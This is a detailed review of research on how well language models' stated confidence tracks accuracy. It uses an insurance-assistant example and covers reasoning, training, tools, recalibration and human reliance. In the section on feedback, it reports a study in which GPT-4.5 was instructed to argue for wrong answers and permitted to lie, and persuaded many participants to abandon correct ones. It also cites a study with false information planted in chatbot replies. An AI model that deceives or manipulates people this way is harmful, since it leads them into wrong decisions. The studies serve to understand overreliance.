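| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

In two of the three pairs, calibration improved much more than discrimination, so the new confidence scores would be only slightly more useful for finding the answers that need checking. R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC was still only 0.537 on graduate-level questions outside mathematics.

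Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. In one case the answer was always "Cleisthenes", but the confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again once it ruled him out. Across many questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, while the ordinary models showed no such trend. Calibration got significantly worse when the researchers removed the passages where a model explored alternatives or went back over its work. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on special training.

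More reasoning can also make a model overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) varied how long two reasoning models worked on each question. Accuracy rose at first and then leveled off, but confidence kept rising, and more answers ended up in ranges such as 90 to 95% without being right more often. Suppose the insurance assistant is right 80% of the time with either a medium or a long reasoning budget, but its average confidence rises from 85% to 93% with the long one. The longer budget costs more and puts more wrong answers above the 90% threshold. In the study, models with longer budgets also failed more often to give their answer in the required format, so the company would have more answers without a usable rating.

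*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict the confidence labels experts had attached to scientific statements, with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On statements about the climate, accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, then fell back to 41.7% with the largest budget. This accuracy measures how well the model judges the experts' confidence, not whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

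These studies suggest that some reasoning usually makes stated confidence more reliable, but the benefit can stop or reverse before the reasoning budget runs out. Where this happens will depend on the model and the questions. A confidence threshold set with one reasoning budget therefore needs retesting with another.

### Before and after the reasoning

The meaning of confidence also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidence given before reasoning can only be about the question, while confidence given afterward can take account of a particular solution. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the best confidence beforehand is 60% every time. Afterward, it should be high for the six right answers and low for the four wrong ones.

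Researchers at the AI company Cohere trained models to give two confidence numbers. They rewarded the first for matching the success rate over many attempts, and the second for matching the result of the attempt itself. With a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems, this reduced ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that used one number, and also gave the best Brier score and AUROC. Accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. With a 30-billion-weight model, the method also gave the lowest ECE on these problems, but not the best Brier score or AUROC.

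An insurance company could use the first number to decide whether a question is worth a long and expensive attempt, and the second to decide whether to release the answer. A threshold fitted to one number would have no clear meaning if applied to the other.

An employee might instead try to judge a model's confidence from the wording of its reasoning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisively models worded each step with three internal signals, based on hidden activations, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Reasoning training alone did not bring the wording closer to these signals. Prompts that had helped ordinary models hedge more faithfully mostly failed with reasoning models.

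The internal signals also conflicted. These are the averages for the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

| | Competition mathematics | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 11% |
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Activation-based confidence | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.80 | 0.61 |
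| Agreement between samples | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These signals describe single steps, and a solution with many sound steps can still reach the wrong answer, so we shouldn't expect the signals to match accuracy. Even so, accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, while the activation-based signal fell by only seven. Someone who read the reasoning would see more hedging on the harder test, but not nearly enough to guess that nine in ten answers were wrong.

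### What further training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" is the best-known evidence that further training can harm calibration. It showed that GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions was higher after further training than after training on text prediction alone.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on open models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. It compared base, instruction-trained and reasoning models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

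Instruction training raised expected calibration error (ECE) in most model families, but not in Mistral's. Many of the trained models put almost all their probability on one answer letter for nearly every question. Such a model can still have a low ECE if its near-constant confidence matches its accuracy.

Such sharpening resembles running the model at a very low temperature. If that were the only change, raising the temperature would restore the old probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed an early chatbot's calibration this way. GPT-4o's token probabilities were far too extreme but still ranked its answers well. However, training can also change which answers get high confidence, and no single temperature can reverse that. A company therefore needs to check discrimination as well as calibration after a model update.

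The reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the probability of the final letter was then close to 1. This would be expected if the reasoning already contains the conclusion and the letter only repeats it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out. They were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but could not test this because they had no access to those methods.

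In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues collected longer answers to scientific and mathematical questions and compared four confidence signals. Only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence had no visible relationship to accuracy in the instruction-trained models and did slightly better in the reasoning models, especially gpt-oss. For the multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the finding that agreement was well calibrated applies to those judgments, not to choosing among four options.

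This seems to conflict with the favorable results of Yoon and colleagues, mostly because the two studies used different standards of comparison. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models do better than ordinary ones, while Müller and colleagues asked whether reasoning models' confidence is accurate. The studies also asked for confidence in different ways, and Yoon and colleagues had the models assess their confidence step by step before choosing a range.

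### Training with a reward for calibration

Developers can also build calibration into the reward, for example with a penalty based on the Brier score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested this on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise.

The paper traces this to the narrow range of numbers the models used before the training. In three models it examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning generates answers, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so it can only reward a number that the model writes. If a model writes "30%" once in 1,000 answers, a batch of 16 attempts at a problem has less than a 2% chance of including it. The model may therefore never learn that a lower number would have scored better.

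After training with the calibration reward, Qwen3-8B still showed the hard-easy effect. It solved 39.1% fewer problems on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper's remedy is a round of training on examples before the reinforcement learning starts. Each example contains an answer and a target confidence, which is halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model also trains on writing low numbers. Across 16 sets of questions, this extra round of training improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the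 same.

### Tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) investigates whether using tools always harms a model's calibration or whether the harm depends on the kind of tool. It divides tools into those that supply evidence, such as web search, and those that verify, such as a code interpreter. Search results can be irrelevant, outdated or wrong, and the model may get no sign of this. Running code gives a definite result, and often an error message when something fails. The paper tests search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so a difference in calibration between the two could come partly from the questions.

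Search can make an assistant both more accurate and more overconfident. Suppose the insurance assistant is right 70% of the time without search, with an average confidence of 75%. With search it is right 85% of the time, but its average confidence is 97%. Search halves the number of errors but widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from five points to 12. A confidence threshold set without search would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

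Supplied evidence doesn't always have this effect. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compared models that had lost ability in different ways, including smaller size, shortened reasoning and damaged memory, and also tested answers based on supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed widely in overconfidence. They were much more overconfident when their memory was partial or outdated than when they had no knowledge of the subject or reasoned from evidence. An assistant with a partial memory of last year's policy terms may therefore be a greater risk than one with no memory of them or one given the current terms.

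### Changes the company doesn't make

Providers of hosted models often let customers choose a fixed version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that customers have no practical way to check that it stays the same. A provider may change its software or hardware to improve performance. It may also change the model itself, for instance to block a newly discovered way around its safety rules.

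The paper's method sends the same request repeatedly and tracks the log-probabilities of the returned tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over many requests. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and an update shifts the average by 0.02, then 100 requests before the update and 100 after give a difference with a standard error of 0.007. The shift is nearly three times that, so the company would probably notice it. In the researchers' tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. It only works with providers that return log-probabilities, and many don't.

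*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the service as a black box and tries to detect changes at minimal cost. These changes include further training, quantization, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original, and a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). A detector can miss a real change or raise a false alarm, and false alarms add up when checks are frequent. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that checked every day would get about 18 a year.

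A correct alarm shows that the system has changed, but not whether the confidence threshold still works. One step of further training may be detectable but leave almost every released answer unchanged, while a new system prompt that asks for shorter answers could shift the confidence scores considerably. To find out whether the threshold still works, the company has to grade new answers and compare their error rate with the old one.

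## Can confidence be corrected for new subject matter without new labels?

Suppose the insurance company starts selling pet insurance. It has thousands of graded answers about cars and travel but none about pets, and it wants to keep using its old recalibration formula. Confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones less well in a new subject. The company also needs to know whether answers given with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time.

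Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on language models acting as judges of other models' answers. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and rated the candidate's correctness from 0 to 1. The candidate answers came from eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, programming and summaries, with 40 answers in each.

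The researchers took a correction from one domain and applied it in another. For each of eight small judges, they applied the correction from each of eight domains to the other seven, which gave 448 transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion weights added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the first 448 with answers from a second model brought the total to 1,176.

### Two correction formulas

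Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic as the temperature setting, but applies it to the finished confidence score, so the answers don't change. It works on the logit of the confidence s, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(s/(1 − s)):

corrected logit = logit(s) ÷ T

A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the odds shrink to their square root, 3 to 1, and the corrected confidence is 0.75. An engineer chooses the T that makes the observed results on the labeled answers most probable.

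Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers:

corrected logit = a × logit(s) + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −1.1, Platt scaling lowers a confidence of 90% to about 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by a reduces the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, and adding b reduces them to about 1:1. Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged and can't move a higher confidence below 50%. If answers rated 90% are right only 40% of the time, Platt scaling can therefore correct the confidence but temperature scaling can't. Platt scaling has two parameters to estimate instead of one, though, which is harder with only a few labels.

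Neither formula improves discrimination. Both are strictly increasing (when a is above zero), so they keep the answers in the same order, and Type-2 AUROC depends only on that order. If the company releases the most confident 60% of its answers, it releases the same answers with or without the correction.

The small judges' average AUROC was 0.611 both before and after temperature scaling. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.588, mainly because the slope *a* was below 0.01 in a fifth of the fits, and a slope that small gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

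### How well borrowed corrections worked

Afrin and Shihab compared corrections from other domains with corrections fitted to 16 labeled answers from the target domain, and tested all of them on the target domain's other 24 answers. These are the results for the 448 main transfers. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
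|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from the seven other domains together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, from 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, from 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

The paper's highlighted comparison, 9% against 34%, changes both the formula and the source of the labels. With the formula held fixed, target labels reduced the share of harmful transfers from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, and that last difference is well within the margin of error. A temperature fitted elsewhere was therefore nearly as good on average as one fitted to the new domain.

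The uncorrected scores were easy to improve, though. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while a constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25. The best correction lowered the average by 0.171 to 0.243, which is barely better than the constant. Most of the gain probably came from reducing extreme confidence, which requires little knowledge of the domain.

A correction borrowed from another domain has less to fix in a better judge and can do more harm. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion weights, Platt scaling fitted on another domain made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.232 before correction. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened that score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. This result comes from only one judge, and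 its 56 transfers reuse the same 320 answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more like a current commercial system than the small judges are.

A judge also has an easier task than the insurance assistant, because it is given the reference answer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested models that answered multiple-choice questions themselves. They compared a temperature fitted to a general collection of instructions and answers with one fitted to questions like those in the test. The figures are expected calibration errors.

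| Model | No correction | Temperature from general data | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The borrowed temperature made two models worse. It worked almost as well as the matched one for OLMo but removed only a small part of Mistral's error. An operator with no labels would not have known which case applied.

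### Why unlabeled questions can't settle it

Even if the assistant is as accurate on pet questions as it was on the earlier questions, the company can't conclude that the old formula still works. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example in which the assistant gives half its answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%. The table applies the example to 200 answers.

| | Right among 100 answers at 25% | Right among 100 answers at 75% | Accuracy |
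|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 25 | 75 | 50% |
| Pets, case A | 25 | 75 | 50% |
| Pets, case B | 75 | 25 | 50% |

The accuracy gap between cars and pets is zero in both cases, and the confidence scores look identical. Yet the calibration error is 0 in case A and 1/2 in case B, where confidence is off by 50 points at both levels. The AUROC is 0.75 in case A and 0.25 in case B, so a confidence threshold in case B would release mostly wrong answers.

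Measuring accuracy requires at least some labels. A further proof covers methods that use only old labels and unlabeled new questions. Suppose the method can't distinguish the pet questions from one another, even by their raw confidence scores. Either a quarter or three quarters of the answers could be right. The method receives identical data in both cases, so it must return the same confidence q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in the first case and |q − 3/4| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 minimizes the larger error, but it is still off by 1/4 in both cases.

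This is a worst case, and real questions differ in informative ways. A method can do better by assuming something about how the new subject relates to the old ones. Its success then depends on that assumption being true, which unlabeled questions alone can't confirm.

### Reweighting the old answers

The most common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the mix of questions changes but questions that look the same are as likely to get a right answer as before. Suppose the company has 100 graded answers, all with the same confidence. Eighty are to short questions, of which 72 are right, and 20 are to long questions, of which 12 are right. Overall accuracy is 84%. If 80% of pet questions are long, each old answer to a long question should count 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times, and each answer to a short one 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 times. The estimated accuracy for pets is then

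(72 × 0.25 + 12 × 4) ÷ 100 = 66%

Although no one has graded a pet answer, the estimate is correct if three conditions hold. First, short pet questions must be as easy as the old short questions, and long pet questions as easy as the old long ones. Second, every kind of pet question must occur among the old questions, because no weight can make up for a kind with no old examples. Third, the weights must be right, which requires at least some unlabeled pet questions. *HappyMap* (2023) makes this last point about reweighting in general.

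In Afrin and Shihab's audit, reweighted Platt scaling had the same average Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling, 0.362. Reweighting didn't help because the old and new domains' questions overlapped too little. The researchers estimated the weights with a classifier that used words and word pairs, and it could usually separate the two domains' questions perfectly. When no old question resembles the new ones, all the old questions get nearly the same weight, so reweighting changes almost nothing. The method did work in an artificial test that met its conditions, where it lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256.

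The classifier may have exaggerated the separation. It learned from only about 40 questions per transfer, and with hundreds of different words as features, it could probably have split 40 questions from a single domain into two groups too. Comparing questions by meaning might also show more overlap, for example between a claim for a stolen car and a claim for a stolen dog.

A correction based on another assumption did worse. The assumption is that the proportion of right answers changes, but the spread of confidence scores among right answers and among wrong answers stays the same. In the audit, this correction worsened the average Brier score by 0.023 and did harm in 49% of transfers.

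### Detecting a failed transfer

Calibration error is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% in the new domain while average confidence falls only from 80% to 75%, the calibration error is at least 15 points. Afrin and Shihab use this to formally certify when a correction has failed. They take the difference in accuracy between the two domains, then subtract the change in average confidence, any mismatch between confidence and accuracy in the old domain, and a margin for sampling error. If more than 10 points remain, the correction is certified as a failure at the 95% confidence level. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so the correction can't be assumed safe.

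On simulated data built from the real records, the certificate detected no failures with 256 labels or fewer, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. The margin explains this. With n labels in each domain and the paper's six candidate corrections, it is

6 × √(6.33 ÷ 2n)

For 16 labels this is 2.67, and a calibration error can't exceed 1, so the certificate could never show a failure. For 1,024 labels it is 0.33, so the rest of the calculation must exceed 0.43 to show one.

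Much of that margin is unnecessary. The certificate already needs labels from the new domain, so the company could compare average confidence with accuracy there and leave the old domain out. This comparison has only two of the six error terms, so its margin is 0.11 with 1,024 labels. The 13% is therefore due more to this certificate than to a limit on what the company can learn from 1,024 labels.

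The accuracy gap was no better as an informal warning. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 with answers from the second model. The only reliable predictor was the uncorrected Brier score on 16 labeled target answers, and those 16 labels would also be enough to fit a new temperature.

### Better calibration, worse decisions

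A correction can improve the Brier score and still lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab simulated a rule that accepted answers with at least 50% confidence, with a penalty of 0.5 for each answer declined. Platt scaling, fitted to all the other domains together, pushed many scores below 50%. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

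The exact average penalty is puzzling, because if an accepted error counted as 1, the average could not exceed 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685. The calculation must have included a larger penalty for errors or some other penalty. Still, the drop in acceptance shows the danger of moving every score past a fixed threshold. Temperature scaling could not have changed any decision here, because it never moves a score across 50%. It could change decisions at the insurance company's threshold of 90%.

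### General-purpose calibrators

Some researchers train one calibrator on many models and subjects so that it will also work on new ones. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) present CalibFormer, a small network trained on three language models and ten classification tasks. They tested it on four other models and eight other tasks, such as detecting abusive comments and choosing the right software tool. It reduced average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.072 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.122 to 0.045 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

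CalibFormer's result is consistent with the proof that some labels or assumptions are necessary, because its prompt includes solved examples from the new task, between five and eight of them in the Gemini test. CalibFormer adjusts the confidence of the next answer based on how confident the model was on each example and whether it was right. In the proof's two worlds, a model would get about two of eight examples right in one and about six in the other, so the data would no longer be identical.

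Most of the improvement also comes from the labels. Fitting a plain temperature to the same examples reduced Phi-4-mini's error to 0.091 and Gemini's to 0.067. CalibFormer's extra gain is useful, but it covers only tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, and Dhar and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a calibrator that needs no new labels. It describes a separate model, also called Pinocchio, that reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. The model was trained on about 32,000 graded answers by seven models. Its AUROC was 0.862 on new answers by those seven and averaged 0.814 on 13 models that were not in its training data, including GPT-6 Astra. New subject matter hardly affected its AUROC. When the researchers left five of the 20 question sets out of training at a time, it averaged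 0.875 on the excluded sets and 0.877 on the included ones.

Pinocchio's calibration transferred less well than its ranking. Its calibration error was 0.21 to 0.30 on four open models it was not trained on. Using about 100 labeled answers from each model reduced this to 0.05 to 0.08. Hayes and colleagues warn that Pinocchio may be miscalibrated on new kinds of data and advise users to test it on a labeled sample first. The company could therefore use such a tool from the first day to decide which pet answers an employee should read first, but not to promise that answers scored above 90% are right 90% of the time.

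### Calibration within every group

A company can also prepare for new questions by making its old correction more detailed. Suppose half of the answers with 80% confidence are about cars and half are about travel, and 90% of the car answers are right but only 70% of the travel answers are. Confidence is calibrated overall, but too low for cars and too high for travel. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap.

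The usual algorithm finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, which is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy multiplied by the share of all answers involved. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy and repeats until all remaining errors are small. In the example, it would give the car answers 90% and the travel answers 70%. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) notes that corrections based on the score alone can't separate answers with the same score. This algorithm also uses the answers' group, so it can separate them and may improve discrimination.

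If travel grows to 90% of the questions, the car and travel corrections stay valid, but answers with the old 80% confidence would be right only 72% of the time. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves more generally that a multicalibrated score carries over to a new domain without new labels if covariate shift holds and the groups can describe how the new mix of questions differs from the old one. If pet questions are in effect a new mix of familiar types, the corrected confidence may still be reliable. If the assistant is worse at pet questions than at the old questions they resemble, the theorem doesn't apply. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to such cases, but its groups depend on the outcomes as well as the questions, and the company can learn the outcomes only by grading answers.

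Corrections may carry over better to new subjects when answers are grouped by something other than subject. Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by features of the model's reasoning and measured how wrong confidence was in the worst topic. On the short factual questions of PopQA, a single correction for all answers left a typical error of about 66 points in that topic. Correcting by topic reduced it to 30 points, and correcting only by features of the reasoning, such as expressed doubt, reduced it to 44. The corrections also worked fairly well on other question sets, although each did best on its own set. Even so, the researchers say their method's main limitation is that it needs labeled data that represents the new domain.

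Multicalibration can also require many more labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching a calibration error of ε takes roughly 1/ε³ labels when the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the permitted error then takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. With a fixed list, the rate is again 1/ε², but the simple method behind that result estimates accuracy separately for every combination of groups. Ten yes-or-no groups, the number in Fedorova and colleagues' reasoning checklist, can form up to 1,024 combinations, so a company with only a few hundred graded answers should keep its list short.

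## Do people rely on stated confidence when they should?

A company can correct its confidence scores for every subject and still release bad answers if people misread the scores. Suppose the insurance company shows an employee a draft answer labeled "60% confident". The label prevents errors only if about 40% of such drafts are wrong, the employee understands this, and the employee can find and fix the mistakes.

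A well-calibrated confidence score may not prevent mistakes. It doesn't help an employee who takes 60% to mean the answer is good enough to use, and an employee who reads the score correctly may still not know the right answer. Many experiments measure only how much people trust an answer, which doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots usually don't display a confidence score, so readers have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

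| Questions and model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but their explanations didn't convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions across a range of confidence levels, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. Readers who expected its usual performance would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

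In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Readers trusted the "sure" answers more, as intended. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and the stated confidence. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

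To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which the two happened to match. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since no participant saw only matching explanations.

However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell anyone what the right answer is. An insurance employee who can look up the policy, or a customer who can ask for an employee, is in a much better position to act on that doubt.

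### What readers take a number to mean

People can read the same confidence percentage in different ways. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Someone who believes that will probably check an "85% confident" answer less carefully than someone who expects 15 in 100 such answers to be wrong.

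The researchers then showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Half of the answers were wrong. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence (85% or 30% in one format), and others showed sources or no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If participants had accepted the stated confidence as accurate, the difference should have been far larger.

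Once the participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right.

Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so their experiment shows how people react to a confidence indicator but not whether an accurate one would help them. The ratings also had no consequences, and people may examine a confidence score more carefully when it concerns their own drug dose.

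### What feedback changes

People might learn from experience how far to trust a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this without showing any confidence scores. In the first three of its four experiments, psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. For each participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

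Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how many switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation. The "unsure" participants discussed a question they had little confidence about, and the "sure" participants discussed the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence.

| Participants | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
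|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. The model changed 89% of unsure participants' answers and 44% of sure participants' answers. Many unsure participants might have switched anyway, but the researchers estimated that guessing would account for only about 40%.

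Feedback made the always-wrong model less persuasive by 28 percentage points among unsure participants and by 27 among sure ones, but people did not learn from it to judge individual answers. All the sure participants started the fifth conversation with the right answer, and the model argued for the wrong one. Of those who had seen the model be right in the previous four conversations, two thirds gave up their correct answer. The model's good record had made them more vulnerable to its first error. Unlike a track record, a sound confidence score for each answer could in principle warn people in this situation.

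Participants also did not always act on their doubts. Unsure participants without feedback rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed both equally. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 77 people who used a chatbot with false information planted in its replies. The people who relied on the chatbot most sometimes hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, but then accepted the false information. A warning that makes people doubt an answer is therefore of little use if they respond by asking the same model about it.

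The persuasion rates are probably higher than for an ordinary assistant, because Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. The students also had no financial reason to be right. But most chatbot users get less feedback than these students did. The insurance company can give its employees feedback by telling them which answers they approved were wrong, and by mixing questions with known answers into their work.

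### Clinicians

Doctors know enough to correct a model, so a useful signal has a better chance of improving their decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI assistant's answer and its citations. The doctors also judged whether the citations supported the assistant's answer. Their accuracy on the questions rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the assistant.

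The signal here was the citations instead of a confidence score, but it worked in much the same way, and the physicians relied on it heavily. The assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 66% of the others.

| | A citation seemed to support the assistant | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
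| Physician right, assistant wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A signal that is usually right is most harmful in the few cases where it accompanies an error. But the second row contains only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so they may have viewed citations more favorably when the answer had already convinced them.

In the published counts, the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. They would have reached 94% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the assistant had it. Even when the physicians saw no supporting citation, the assistant was the one who was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only one of them was. The physicians therefore trusted the assistant too much when a citation seemed to fit and too little when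 none did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomized trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

Other clinicians have rarely followed good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. A display that made them more cautious about the AI's advice would have made little sense, since their main problem was ignoring correct advice.

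Confidence scores can make people accept more of an AI's answers without necessarily improving their decisions. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a new scoring system reduced the share of AI diagnoses that clinicians overrode from 88% to 33%. They overrode only 1.7% of predictions with a confidence of 90 to 99%. If 5% of those predictions were wrong, the overrides could have caught at most about a third of the errors.

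*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people assessing pathology cases relied more on the AI's suggestion when they were under time pressure, and that those with more experience relied on it less. An insurance employee with a long queue may therefore approve low-confidence answers without properly checking them, even though the threshold held those answers back for review.

### Displays that reduce overreliance

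Some ways of showing uncertainty make people more careful. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when those answers began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Warren and colleagues cite experiments from before chatbots in which numerical confidence improved people's performance or brought their trust closer to the system's accuracy. In another study they cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

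Rejecting some correct answers is acceptable if checking is cheap. At the insurance company's prices, the extra checks that a display prompts save at least as much as they cost if at least one in ten catches an error. Someone who can't check and replaces a correct answer with a guess is worse off.

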